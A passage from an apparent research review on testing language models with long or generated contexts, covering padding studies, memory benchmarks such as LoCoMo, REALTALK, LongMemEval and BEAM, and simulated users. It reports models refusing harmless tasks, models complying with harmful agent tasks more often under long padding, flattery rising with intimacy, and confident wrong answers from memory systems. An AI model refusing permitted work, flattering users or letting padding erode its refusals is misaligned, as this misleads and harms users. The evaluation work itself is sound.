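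Their padding was of four kinds: random tokens, fiction, encyclopedia and textbook passages related to the type of task, and descriptions of other tasks. They added up to 200,000 tokens, either before or after the task description. Their main results are for random tokens after the task:

| Model | Claimed window | Score on harmless tasks | Refusals of harmful tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1M tokens | fell from 80% to 40% | rose from about 5% to about 40% |
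| Grok 4 Fast | 2M tokens | fell to zero | fell from about 80% to 10% or 40% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128K tokens | fell by 10 points | fell slightly, then jumped near the limit |
| GPT-5 | 400K tokens | stable up to 10K, then untested | high throughout |

The paper's abstract puts Grok's refusal rate at about 10% with 200,000 tokens of padding, but the results section describes it as half the original 80%, which would be 40%. Refusals fell in either case, but it is unclear by how much.

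GPT-4.1-nano completed the most harmful tasks when the padding was fiction, followed by related text, random tokens, and descriptions of other tasks. Grok showed no clear order. The GPT-4.1-nano result doesn't necessarily contradict Chroma's finding that shuffling the padding helps models find a sentence, because shuffled essays still consist of sentences, unlike random tokens, and finding a sentence is a different task from carrying out instructions.

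Padding before the task did less harm than padding after it, for both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok. In a long chat, the old material comes before the newest request, so the table probably overstates the decline for a new request late in a session. The table is closer to the programmer's morning rule about deleting files, which the model must still follow after a day of tool output. Hadeliya and colleagues also note that real contexts may contain code or tool logs instead of their four kinds of padding. The services they used to access the models may also have added their own safety filters.

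### Refusals from confusion

An agent may refuse because a request is harmful or because it has lost track of what it is doing, and the refusal rate doesn't distinguish the two. GPT-4.1-nano illustrates this. Its score on harmful tasks fell to about a third. Its score on harmless tasks halved, so suppose that its ability halved. The share of harmful tasks it didn't refuse fell from 95% to 60%. Together these would leave

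0.5 · 0.60 / 0.95 ≈ 0.32

of the original score, close to the third that the researchers measured. The estimate is rough, because a refused task can still earn partial credit and some of the harmless tasks may have met with refusals too. Still, it suggests that lost ability did at least as much as refusal to lower the harm. At 800,000 tokens the model refused less than at 200,000, and its ability declined further all the same.

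Grok's falling refusal rate may reflect a loss of capability rather than of caution. At 200,000 tokens, the model couldn't complete harmless tasks either, so it was unlikely to complete harmful ones, and a nonsensical reply needn't count as a refusal. Grok also refused some harmless tasks. In a small share of refusals, the agents had already called tools, and these late refusals became relatively more common with longer padding, especially for Grok. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggers some refusals.

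Harmless questions give clearer evidence, because models have no moral reason to refuse a question about an imaginary guild. Eliav asked models questions about the invented star systems and guilds that contained a false detail. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined none of these questions at 2,000 tokens and 90% at 128,000. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 15% at 2,000 tokens to 79% at 512,000, and Gemini 3.5 Flash from almost none to 25%. The models rarely accepted the false detail, and on separate questions about facts that the text never gave, they never invented an answer in 5,760 cases. In one of the layouts, three quarters of Sonnet 5's failures on ordinary recall questions at 512,000 tokens were replies that it had insufficient information.

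Chroma also saw models refuse an even simpler harmless task, copying out one word repeated many times with a single different word among them. GPT-4.1 declined 2.55% of the time, typically from about 2,500 words on, with replies such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that". Claude Opus 4 declined 2.89% of the time and sometimes mentioned copyright. A judge that reads only the reply could easily mistake either for a safety refusal. Models can also end long searches early when no moral issue is involved. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that four leading models gave up, or gave uncertain wrong answers, long before they had filled their context windows.

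Testers can check whether confusion is causing refusals by also counting refusals on harmless tasks with the same padding. If the refusal rate rises by 30 percentage points on harmful tasks and by 25 on harmless ones, most of the rise on harmful tasks has little to do with harm.

### Related documents and earlier work

Padding can also be related to the harmful request. *LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) paired harmful instructions with documents averaging about 5,400 words. All 16 models gave safe replies less often than with a short instruction alone. GPT-4o, for example, fell from 73.7% to 40.4%. To separate the effect of content from that of length, the researchers tested four models on 400 instructions with no document, random words, an unrelated document, and the related document. The last three were equally long. All four models were least safe with the related document,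 and about equally safe with random words and unrelated documents.

A second experiment in *LongSafety* varied the length of the related text. The Llama 3.1 models became steadily less safe as the text grew. The safety of GPT-4o and its smaller version dropped sharply with the first 500 words, which were the most relevant, and changed little after that. A tester who tested only the instruction alone and the instruction with the full document would have attributed the whole drop to length for both families.

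An agent's own earlier work can make it safer. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, Sun, Liu and Weng (2026) had seven open models complete up to 20 ordinary tasks before a harmful request. After 20 tasks, every model acted safely more often than with none, by 9 to 52 percentage points. A single task raised Llama 3.1 8B's rate of safe behavior from 6% to 39%. On AgentHarm, which Hadeliya and colleagues also used, the average gain was 23 points. Hadeliya and colleagues pasted task descriptions into the context for the agent to ignore, whereas Sun, Liu and Weng had the agent do the tasks.

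Sun and colleagues then replaced parts of the history. Twenty real tasks raised the safety rate of Qwen3-30B from 59% to 79%, while twenty empty exchanges lowered it from 60% to 50%. Sorting contexts by the number of earlier exchanges therefore leaves a ζ of at least 0.29 for this model, because contexts with the same number gave safety rates 29 points apart. A stand-in that matched real use only in the number of exchanges could misestimate the safety rate by 29 points.

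They also kept the requests but replaced the agent's replies with short agreeable sentences. On AgentHarm, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's safety rate from 35% to 91%. On a separate test of ordinary tool use, it cut the model's score from 78% to 50%, because the model learned from the false replies that it could answer in plain text without calling its tools. After real work, its score on that test rose from 79% to 87%. Much of the apparent safety gain from the false replies may therefore come from the model no longer calling its tools. The safety gain after real work is harder to explain this way, though the results cover only small and mid-sized open models and histories of up to 20 tasks.

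The make-up of the padding also matters for sycophancy. *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, from MIT EECS, reports that random text from synthetic chats made some models more agreeable. Eliav cites 80,433 trials by Prasad (2026) in which the padding's leaning towards agreement or correction mattered much more than its length.

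## Generated friendships and real ones: LoCoMo and REALTALK

Essays, random tokens and finished tasks leave out what builds up between two people who keep talking. To include that in a test, researchers usually have language models write the conversation. The best-known example is LoCoMo, a set of chats between pairs of invented people, each spanning several months. Three of its makers later helped collect REALTALK, a set of real chats of similar length, and compared the two.

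### How LoCoMo makes a friendship

Before LoCoMo, tests of long open-ended chat covered at most five sessions. Maharana, Lee and colleagues (2024) aimed for dozens in *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents*. They set up two agents, each run by a language model, and gave each one a persona, a set of statements about who it is. They then created a timeline of life events for each agent, called a temporal event graph. Every event has to fit the persona, and links show which events caused which. For example, an agent whose persona is a nurse who misses the sea could quit her job in February, move to the coast in April because she quit, and adopt a neighbour's dog in June.

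The agents then write to each other, one dated session at a time. Each has a memory module that stores material from earlier sessions and retrieves what is relevant, so the nurse's friend can ask in June how the move went. The agents can also send pictures and comment on them. Human annotators then filter and edit the chats to keep them consistent across sessions and with the timelines.

LoCoMo's events are written before the chat, so the tester already has an answer key. In one task, a model reads the chat and reconstructs the events, and the tester compares its list with the timeline. To make an answer key for a real chat, someone would have to read every message and decide what had happened.

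The same design makes the chats tidier than real ones, because annotators remove the contradictions that build up in real histories and every session is meant to convey events.

### Size, questions and scores

The ten conversations in the release that researchers now use average 27 sessions, 588 turns and roughly 17,400 tokens each (Zheng, McKee and colleagues, 2025, *Goal-Directed Search Outperforms Goal-Agnostic Memory Compression in Long-Context Memory Tasks*). In one, Deborah and Jolene talk in 30 sessions from January to September 2023, about eight days apart, with some 23 turns in each. That is little text for eight months, since the students in Jain and colleagues' study accumulated about twice as much in two weeks with a chatbot.

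Other papers report different sizes for LoCoMo. *Hindsight is 20/20* (2025) lists 50 conversations averaging 9,209 tokens, which matches an earlier version of the dataset. It also describes them as conversations between humans, so someone who read only that paper would think LoCoMo was organic context.

*Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (2026) uses 1,540 test questions about the ten conversations. Of these, 841 need only one turn of the chat, 282 need several turns combined, 321 concern dates and the order of events, and 96 need outside knowledge or a reasonable inference. Many testers drop a further category, adversarial questions that rest on a false premise, because it has no reference answers. *Synthius-Mem* (2026), however, describes this category as essential for catching systems that make things up.

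According to *Beyond Recall* (2026), GPT-4 Turbo scored 32.1% in the original study and people scored 87.9%. These are F1 scores, which compare the words of an answer with the words of the reference. If P is the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference, and R the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer, then

F1 = 2 · P · R / (P + R).

Suppose the reference is "7 May 2023" and the model replies "She moved on 7 May 2023". Precision is 3/6, recall is 1, and F1 is 0.67, although the answer is right. Many later papers let a language model judge whether the answer is correct, which gives higher figures. Zheng and colleagues gave a model the full chat and scored its answers both ways, getting 21.4% by F1 and 46.7% by judge. The 94.4% that *Synthius-Mem* reports is therefore not comparable with the 32.1% from 2024. It is also slightly above 93.6%, which penfieldlabs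 (2026) calculated in *We audited LoCoMo* as the most a perfect system could score, given 99 errors in the answer key.

All of these scores measure recall. *Beyond Recall* points out that the right answers are literal facts from the sessions and that LoCoMo's questions don't test reasoning about how a person behaves.

### Ten strangers and a messaging app

To collect real chats for *REALTALK*, Lee, Maharana and colleagues (2025) recruited ten people aged 18 to 25, paired them with strangers, and had them write to each other on a messaging app for up to 21 days. They paid participants $20 an hour and required at least 50 messages a day. Participants could make up what they wrote about themselves. The study produced ten conversations of about 17,000 tokens each, so each person took part in two on average.

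The real messages differ visibly from LoCoMo's. They contain typos and slang, and people often send several in a row before the other person answers. Their timing is very uneven. The median gap before a reply was 2.22 minutes, but a few long silences, the longest of 27.9 hours, raised the mean to 20.98 minutes. LoCoMo dates each session but doesn't reproduce this uneven timing within sessions.

Other differences concern feelings. Lee and colleagues found a wider emotional range in the real chats, slower growth of intimacy, and more variation from one person to the next. They measure the diversity of sentiment as entropy,

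H = −Σ p_k · log p_k,

where p_k is the share of a person's messages with sentiment k. Entropy is zero when every message has the same sentiment and highest when all sentiments are equally common.

To see how it behaves, take three sentiments and logarithms to base 2, so that the maximum is log₂ 3, or about 1.58. Out of 20 messages, a cheerful generated speaker writes 18 positive ones, one neutral and one negative. The shares are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, and

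H = 0.137 + 0.216 + 0.216 ≈ 0.57.

A real speaker who writes ten positive, six neutral and four negative messages has shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and

H = 0.5 + 0.521 + 0.464 ≈ 1.49.

The measure does not show which sentiment is most common. A speaker with 18 negative messages, one neutral and one positive also gets 0.57, although a chatbot would need to treat the two speakers very differently. It does not reflect the order of messages either, so a person whose mood changes by the hour can score the same as one who has a good fortnight followed by a bad week.

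Intimacy progression is the slope of a line through scores for how intimate the messages are. The standard formula for such a slope is

b = Σ (t_i − t̄)(y_i − ȳ) / Σ (t_i − t̄)²,

where y_i is the intimacy score at time t_i, and t̄ and ȳ are the averages. A positive slope means that the two people grow closer. Ten of the 16 slopes in one of Lee and colleagues' tables are negative, so growing closer was hardly the rule.

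Slopes are hard to compare between chats that cover such different spans. Suppose a real pair and a generated pair both go from 0.3 to 0.4 on the intimacy scale, the real pair in 21 days and 1,050 messages and the generated pair in eight months and 588 messages. The real pair grows closer about twelve times as fast per day, but the generated pair grows closer 1.8 times as fast per message. Which pair is slower therefore depends on whether the slope is measured per day or per message.

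### Questions about the real chats

REALTALK has 728 memory questions, although its category counts add up to 734. Lee and colleagues had models answer the questions with the full chat in context and again with only a list of key events. Accuracy was lower with the list. This matters for products that keep a memory profile, because a profile is also a short list of what a person or program selected as important at the time.

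Zheng and colleagues found a loss on LoCoMo too, though it might be expected to be smaller there because the chats were generated from a list of events. By their judge, a model with the full chat answered 46.7% of the questions correctly, while four systems that process the chat into stored memories got between 18.0% and 37.7%. The gap was widest on questions that need a single turn, where the full chat gave 63.0% and the best of the four systems 46.7%. On questions about time, three of the four did better than the full chat, one of them only barely, perhaps because a short dated note is easier to use than a remark about "last Saturday". A small model that they trained to search the original messages instead reached 66.8% overall.

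The evidence for raw text is mixed. Maharana and colleagues found in 2024 that search worked particularly well when they first turned the chats into a database of statements about each speaker. A statement such as "Jolene has a snake" loses the joke around it but is easy to find. The better form depends on the questions, which nobody knows in advance in real use.

### How fair the comparison is

Ten people are very few for a claim about how people in general write. If a quarter of all users have some habit, such as going silent after an argument, the chance that none of ten randomly chosen people has it is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. These ten were also all young adults, and a retired couple would probably use less slang and perhaps send fewer messages in a row. The sample is enough to show that real chats can differ from LoCoMo in a given way, but not how common each pattern is.

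The quota is a bigger problem for some of the findings, because people who must send 50 messages a day can meet it faster by splitting one thought into several messages and replying immediately while the other person is online. Runs of messages and short gaps between them may therefore come partly from the study's rules. The quota also removes long absences like those in the companion data.

Paying and pairing participants affects the emotional measures. Strangers matched by a researcher may have little reason to confide in each other, so slow growth of intimacy may reflect the study's design more than the nature of friendship. Participants were also free to invent, so some of the lives in REALTALK may be as fictional as Deborah's and less consistent, although real time did pass between their messages.

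Language models from 2024 or earlier wrote LoCoMo's chats, and a current model with better instructions might well produce more varied ones. Lee and colleagues offer some evidence that instructions alone won't close the gap between generated and real chats. They asked models to continue a chat in place of one of the participants, and the models did poorly when given only the chat history. Training them further on that person's chats helped.

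Neither dataset contains an assistant. In the companion data, a model wrote more than half of the messages. Models wrote both sides of LoCoMo, before the editing, and neither side of REALTALK. A model that answers questions about REALTALK is reading messages between two strangers. It has no earlier opinions to defend and no user who has repeatedly thanked it. Neither dataset has much of the work that people use assistants for. REALTALK is an organic record of how these people wrote to each other, but as a test of assistants it is still a stand-in for real use.

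### Which differences could change behaviour

Lee and colleagues tested recall and imitation. They didn't measure whether a model flatters more or refuses less after a real chat than after a generated one, so what follows is a guess about which of the differences they found would matter in such a test.

Typos and slang are mostly style. They can hurt recall, since a search for "Jolene" won't find "jolnee". A model may also pick up the user's casual tone, but a misspelling seems unlikely to make it endorse a bad plan. Several messages in a row from one person probably matter even less, because most assistants answer each message as it comes.

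A model can't see the gaps between replies unless the software writes the times into the context. With those times, it could infer from a silence of 27.9 hours that the user's morning interview is over, or that she went quiet after an answer she disliked. A tester should reproduce the gaps if the product shows the model timestamps and can otherwise ignore them.

Emotional range is more likely to change behaviour. A model that talks only with cheerful users rarely has to choose between comforting someone and telling her she is wrong, a choice that the landlord quarrel from the first section requires. Intimacy could also change behaviour if a model contradicts a user less readily after weeks of confidences. Generated chats in which closeness grows too fast would then overstate the effect, and a study that used REALTALK's strangers might miss it.

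Variation between people changes no single reply, but it can change the average a great deal. Suppose a model flatters 10% of the time when the intimacy of a chat is below 0.6 on some scale, and 50% of the time above it. Ten generated users, all at 0.5, give a rate of 10%. Now take ten real users, six at 0.3 and four at 0.8. Their average is also 0.5, but the rate is

0.6 · 0.10 + 0.4 · 0.50 = 0.26.

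A designer who exactly matched the average intimacy of real chats would still underestimate the flattery by 16 points, and all of the error would come from the four users who had grown close.

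## LongMemEval and other generated histories of assistant use

Unlike LoCoMo and REALTALK, *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses conversations between a user and an assistant. The chats are generated, and the benchmark has 500 questions about what the user and the assistant said. It has become one of the standard tests for memory systems.

### How LongMemEval builds a history

Wu and colleagues began by creating the questions for LongMemEval. They listed 164 attributes of a person, such as occupation, favourite shops, surgeries and musical instruments, and had Llama 3 70B write a long paragraph of invented personal facts about each. They then used models to generate about 1,000 questions of each type from these paragraphs, and human experts kept and rewrote about 5%.

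LongMemEval next splits each answer into evidence statements, the separate facts needed to work it out. For instance, a question might ask how many instruments the user owns, and the answer might be three, because she bought a piano, inherited a violin and got a ukulele for her birthday. Each statement gets its own chat, called an evidence session, in which one model plays the user and another the assistant for up to ten rounds. The prompt tells the user model to mention the fact in passing, so the simulated user might ask how often a piano needs tuning and add that she has just bought one. Annotators edited about 70% of these sessions, often to make the wording more colloquial.

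A program then mixes the evidence sessions with filler. A quarter of the filler comes from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that people shared, and a quarter comes from UltraChat, which language models generated. The other half consists of simulated sessions about other attributes. The program shuffles all the sessions and assigns them random dates in May 2023, unless the question depends on particular dates.

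The S version has about 50 sessions per question. Wu and colleagues put its length at about 115,000 tokens, while *Where to Look and What to Use* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 103,000. The counts may differ because models split text into tokens differently. The M version has 500 sessions and about 1.5 million tokens.

The questions cover five abilities. Information extraction means recalling a detail from one session, and multi-session reasoning means combining details from several, as with the three instruments. Knowledge updates require the current value of something that has changed, such as the number of instruments after she sells the violin. Temporal reasoning involves dates. Abstention means recognising that the history doesn't contain the answer, and 30 questions with a false premise test it.

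### A haystack made of chats

Wu and colleagues aptly compare their method to the needle test. In a history of 50 sessions, three would be about the instruments. Of the other 47, about 12 would come from ShareGPT, 12 from UltraChat and 23 from the simulated pool. The woman with the piano would therefore ask questions that came from about a dozen real strangers, and her other sessions would come from paragraphs that a model wrote one at a time, without a shared character. The program keeps out facts that would spoil the answer but does nothing else to connect the sessions, so no friend's name recurs and no project continues for weeks.

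The assistant's replies come from more than one model. ChatGPT wrote those in the ShareGPT sessions, and Llama 3 wrote those in the simulated sessions. A model under test reads all of them as its own past replies. The dates are also artificial, since 500 sessions spread over one month would mean about 16 a day.

The prompt tells the user model to write one or two simple sentences, because real users often don't bother to write long messages. This helps with the known tendency of simulated users to write too much. The prompt also asks for a neutral tone and forbids reactions such as "thanks". These rules save space and do no harm to a recall test, but in a test of flattery they would remove much of what might make a model more agreeable over time.

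LongMemEval was a hard recall test for the models of 2024. GPT-4o answered 87.0% of the questions correctly from the evidence sessions alone and 60.6% from the full S history. Llama 3.1 70B fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. In August 2024, Wu and colleagues also tested ChatGPT's own memory feature. They typed in histories of three to six sessions by hand, then asked 97 questions in new sessions. ChatGPT with GPT-4o got 57.7% right, compared with 91.8% when the same model read the whole short history. It usually saved a fact at once and lost it later, when it condensed its notes.

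The S version fits into the context window of most current models, so penfieldlabs, who work on a memory product, call it a test of the context window rather than of memory. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini scored 50.6% with the full history and 68.4% with about 8,900 tokens selected by their search system. On M, the model scored 12.2% in the full-history run, which could take in only 128,000 tokens. *LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) contains 451 questions about records of agents working on websites instead of personal chats.

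### BEAM's planned dialogues

Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond a Million Tokens*, object to histories pieced together from different users' short sessions. The topics change abruptly, so a model can easily tell the pieces apart and needs less long-range reasoning. Their benchmark, BEAM, has 100 conversations of 100,000 to 10 million tokens, each with a single invented user and a storyline.

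Each conversation starts from a topic, a dated timeline, and a user profile with a personality type, relatives and friends. A model turns these into a plan with several stages, then writes dated bullet points for each stage. GPT-4.1 adds three points to every stage to create contradictions, changed facts and standing instructions. Llama 3.3 70B writes the user's questions from the plan, and another model answers them as the assistant. The simulated user replies at most twice when the assistant asks a question, and can ask up to two follow-up questions. One plan is too small for a 10-million-token conversation, so conversations of that length use ten linked plans, which might cover the preparations for a trip, the trip itself and the memories afterwards.

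GPT-4.1-mini picks points from the plan, finds the messages based on them, and drafts a question and answer. A human checks the drafts and keeps 20 per conversation. Scores fell as the dialogues grew, even for models with a million-token context window.

BEAM's user has a continuous life, unlike LongMemEval's. But BEAM contains no real messages, whereas about a quarter of LongMemEval's filler came from real people. BEAM's designers also chose the rate of contradictions, one for every stage of the plan, and nobody has measured how often real users contradict themselves to an assistant.

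### Errors in the answer key

LoCoMo's events existed before its chats, but its question-and-answer pairs came from the finished conversations. The penfieldlabs audit found 99 errors in the 1,540 answers (6.4%). One answer names a Ferrari 488 GTB, although the chat mentions only "this beauty" and the picture's caption describes only a red sports car. The car's model name appears only in a search phrase for stock photos, which no memory system reads. In another case, someone says "last Saturday" on a Thursday, but the answer key gives a Sunday. Another 24 answers credit the wrong speaker.

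A separate check in *LazyMem* (2026) found errors in 19 of 314 LoCoMo answers, about 6%, which agrees well with the audit. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) mentions several reports of wrong labels in LongMemEval. In September 2025 the LongMemEval project released cleaned histories because some sessions interfered with the right answers, according to its README, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces. For example, if a stranger's ShareGPT chat mentions "my guitar", the woman with three instruments could appear to have four.

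These errors matter more as systems improve. Let e be the share of wrong answers in the key and a the system's accuracy on the other questions. If a correct reply always fails against a wrong key, the share of the system's apparent failures that are really errors in the key is

e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − a)).

With e = 0.064, that is 12% for a system with a = 0.5 and 41% for one with a = 0.9. *Route to Remember* (2026) reports that, on another generated benchmark, 33 of the 97 questions that all five methods failed had a reference answer that the cited evidence didn't support. In another 11% of cases, the judge rejected a reply that contained the reference answer word for word.

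Judges can also be too lenient. penfieldlabs wrote deliberately wrong replies to all 1,540 LoCoMo questions, and the usual judge, GPT-4o mini, accepted 62.81% of them. The judge rejected about 89% of replies with wrong names and dates but accepted nearly two thirds of vague replies on the right topic. A system that finds the right conversation but no specific details in it can therefore score quite well.

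Another fault is that models can answer some questions without reading the history. If a user mentions a trip to a real museum and the question asks which city it was in, a model may be able to answer from its training data. *Ground Truth First* (Spencer, 2026) cites a test called MemGym, on which leading models scored 70 to 85% from prior knowledge when it used real names. Invented names prevent this, and a control run without any history measures how often models still guess correctly.

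### Fixing the facts before the text

In July 2026 Spencer, an independent researcher, reversed the usual order by starting with a timeline of facts about a fictional user. A program called the life-script sampler generates the timeline without a language model, and the same random seed always produces the same timeline. Each fact has a validity interval, the period during which it is true, and a class that ranges from permanent to ephemeral. The script also sets whether the assistant learns each fact from a chat, an email the user sent, or an email she received.

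If a user's employer has values v₁, v₂, … with start days s₁, s₂, … and end days e₁, e₂, …, the right answer on day t is

v_i, where s_i ≤ t < e_i.

Suppose the scripted user works at a bakery until day 30 and at a bank from then on, and has a cold from day 40 to day 47. The correct answer to "Where do I work?" is the bakery at three weeks and the bank at nine. The cold is also over by nine weeks, but people rarely write to an assistant to say they have recovered. Anyone writing the answer key from the chat alone would have to guess whether she was still ill, whereas the script records when the cold ended.

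A language model, Amazon Nova Pro, then turns each event into a chat or an email from a list of facts the text must contain. A verifier checks that every fact is there and has the text rewritten if one is missing. Templates then produce the questions from the script, not from the text. Finally, a model reads everything and tries to answer each question. It answered 215 of 220. The other five depended on facts stated only in a third party's email, and the model declined to assert them.

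The verifier checks for missing facts but not for added ones, so an added phrase such as "my guitar" could pass. Spencer found one case in which the writing model had made something up.

### The ranking reverses between three and nine weeks

Spencer compared four memory systems over nine weeks. A curated map is a fixed-size page of notes that a model maintains, dropping old material when the page is full. A vector store keeps every record and fetches those most similar to the question. A graph stores people, things and the relations between them as a network, and records the source of each claim. A layered system puts a curated summary on top of a graph. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered every question, with the memory of the system being tested in its context.

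There were 108 questions at each date, spread across six invented users, and Spencer ran each question three times. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and the last column covers only questions about the earliest facts.

| Memory | Week 3 | Week 6 | Week 9 | Early facts, week 3 → week 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curated map | 81.2 | 79.6 | 78.4 | 96.3 → 72.2 |
| Vector store | 75.3 | 68.8 | 74.7 | 88.9 → 70.4 |
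| Graph | 75.9 | 79.0 | 90.4 | 94.4 → 100 |
| Layered system | 80.2 | 85.8 | 93.2 | 100 → 100 |
| Full history in context | 82.4 | 85.8 | 88.9 | 99 over all dates |
| No history | 16.0 | 16.4 | 16.7 | not given |

At three weeks the map got 17 more answers right than the graph out of 324, but at nine weeks the graph got 39 more right than the map. A developer who tested for only three weeks would have chosen the map, which was worse for anyone who stayed longer. The map fell behind because it had discarded old facts. With the full history in context, the model got 160 of 162 early-fact questions right, so length alone wasn't the problem. The vector store kept everything and still did badly, apparently because newer records on similar subjects crowded out the old ones.

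Spencer's test accounts for the small sample of six users. If the longer history made no difference to the comparison, each user's shift would be as likely to favour the map as the graph, so all 2⁶ = 64 patterns of shifts would be equally likely. Under a second judge, DeepSeek V3.2, all six shifts favoured the graph. Only that pattern and its reverse are so extreme, so p = 2/64, or 0.031. Under the main judge, Claude Sonnet 5, one user showed no shift. Reversing a shift of zero changes nothing, so four patterns are as extreme as the observed one, and p = 4/64, or 0.063.

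Other rankings depended on the judge. At nine weeks, the layered system scored 93.2% and the full history 88.9% when Claude judged the answers, but when DeepSeek judged them, the layered system got 260 right and the full history 272. DeepSeek's scores were about 8 to 12 points lower throughout.

Knowing every fact in advance also let Spencer trace errors to their source, at least for the users with shorter histories. Systems missed 24.2% of the questions about facts they had stored wrongly or not at all, compared with 1.6% of those about facts they had stored correctly. In one case, a system recorded a permanent allergy as the user's current state of health, then overwrote it with a passing cold.

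The full nine-week history is at most about 5,200 tokens, less than a sixth of what the students in Jain and colleagues' study accumulated on average in two weeks. The map was limited to about 1,200 tokens. The reversal would presumably come later with a higher limit and sooner with a more talkative user, so the nine-week figure is a poor guide to when a real product would start to forget.

There are other reasons for caution. Spencer, the study's only author, designed the layered system after seeing an earlier version fail on the shorter histories, and released it as a software library. AI assistants ran the experiments and drafted the analyses under Spencer's direction. Four of the six users came from one template and two from another, and users from the same template share an outline of events at work. Spencer also concedes that generated users are tidier than real ones.

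### What better bookkeeping changes

In the notation of the first section, with correct answers as the behaviour, the error in any such score has two parts:

score − r(D) = (score − r(D′)) + (r(D′) − r(D)).

A sound answer key and a careful judge reduce the uncertainty that grading errors add to a score. On LoCoMo, that uncertainty could be several points, enough to reorder systems with similar scores. Writing the facts before the chats also makes longer histories practical, because the sampler can cover a year as easily as three weeks and no one has to reread the chats to learn which facts are still true.

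The second bracket depends on how far the histories differ from real ones, and correcting the key doesn't reduce that difference. Spencer's users have consistent lives, and a model writes everything they say. The generator has settings for messier text, but the study didn't set them very high. Running the generator for longer would produce more text of the same kind.

These benchmarks also don't measure disposition. *Beyond Recall* points out that in LongMemEval, as in LoCoMo, every target is a fact that someone stated in the chat. LongMemEval's preference questions come closest to measuring disposition, since they ask for personal advice and have a description of a good reply instead of a fixed answer. But the judge passes any reply that recalls the user's information and uses it correctly. If the user loves her expensive new piano and asks whether to buy a second one, a reply that cheerfully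 agrees could pass as easily as one that mentions the cost.

Spencer also measured how often a system admits that it doesn't know. When the layered system was wrong, it gave a confident, specific answer 93.9% of the time, compared with 62.7% for the vector store. It made fewer errors in total, but a user would have had a harder time noticing them. Spencer could measure this because the script shows which answers are wrong.

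Scripted histories could still help test a model's disposition. A researcher could generate many pairs of histories that differ in one entry, such as whether the user has thanked the assistant every week, and count how often the model takes the user's side in a quarrel. That would be a fair test of whether the thanks matter in generated chats, but it wouldn't show how often real users say thank you, or whether a model reacts to a simulated user's thanks as it does to a real person's.

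## Simulated users beside human ones

LongMemEval and BEAM both use a model to play the user, as do newer memory tests such as *Momento* (2026). In *Momento*, Qwen3.6 plays users whose preferences and goals change from session to session. The resulting history can resemble a real one only if the model plays a person well. Researchers can check this by giving people and models the same task and comparing what they write.

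### The same tasks for people and models

τ-bench is a test in which an AI agent handles customer service for an airline or an online shop. The agent has to follow company policy and make the right changes in a database, while a language model plays the customer from written instructions. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, put people in the customer's place. They recruited 451 adults in the United States through a crowd-work site and collected three human conversations for each of the 165 tasks. Then 31 simulators did the same tasks with the same agent, GPT-5.2.

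The researchers compared the customers' messages on four dimensions: communication style, information pattern (how much the customer reveals and how early), clarification (questions and hedging), and reaction to errors. The table gives one or two examples from each.

| Dimension | Measure | People | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | turns of at most three words | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
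| Communication style | polite turns | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Information pattern | names, numbers and other identifiers per turn | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8B) |
| Clarification | turns that express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o) |
| Error reaction | turns that change approach | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) |

In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier, and the agent asks for a name and ZIP code. The human customer typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave those details in a full sentence and added that it unfortunately didn't remember the order number. It finished in three turns, compared with eight for the person.

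To score a simulator, Zhou and colleagues compare its value M on each measure with the human value H:

score = 100 · 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H).

A score of 100 means the simulated and human values are equal. GPT-4o scores 7 for short turns and 48 for politeness. An overall index averages the four dimensions with two other scores, which measure how closely the agent's success rate and the simulator's ratings of the agent match those from people. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. More capable models were not reliably better at simulating users.

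The word lists behind these measures are crude. The error-reaction figures, for example, cover every turn, whether or not the agent had just made a mistake.

### An easier customer

The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks when people played the customers, and more, up to 77.8%, with most of the general-purpose simulators. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode". If a customer supplies every identifier at once, the agent doesn't have to work out which order she means, and if she politely suggests another approach after a mistake, she does part of the agent's work.

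Politeness and extra detail may not explain the whole gap. τ-bench counts a task as done only if the database ends up exactly as planned, so a person who skims the instructions and forgets one item can make a good agent fail. In 70.6% of the human conversations that τ-bench scored as failures, the person thought the task had succeeded. With four simulators trained to imitate people, success rates were lower than with real users, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the simulators' poor grasp of complex instructions. A poor grasp of the instructions may also explain some of the failures with people. The researchers used GPT-5 to identify and discard careless role-play, which should limit the problem.

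Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that simulators can also make an agent look worse. They chose 18 of the shop tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels, based on how often GPT-4o succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer. On tasks where it had never succeeded, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with American participants. On tasks where it had succeeded in 60% of runs, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people. Part of this pattern follows from the design, since a success rate of zero cannot fall when the task is tried again. Averaged over the six levels, the simulated rate is 50% by construction and the human rate was 45.2%, a much smaller gap than in Zhou and colleagues' study.

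The agent's success rate also depended on the simulator. On all 115 shop tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. Simulators represented some people better than others, with an average error across difficulty levels of 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

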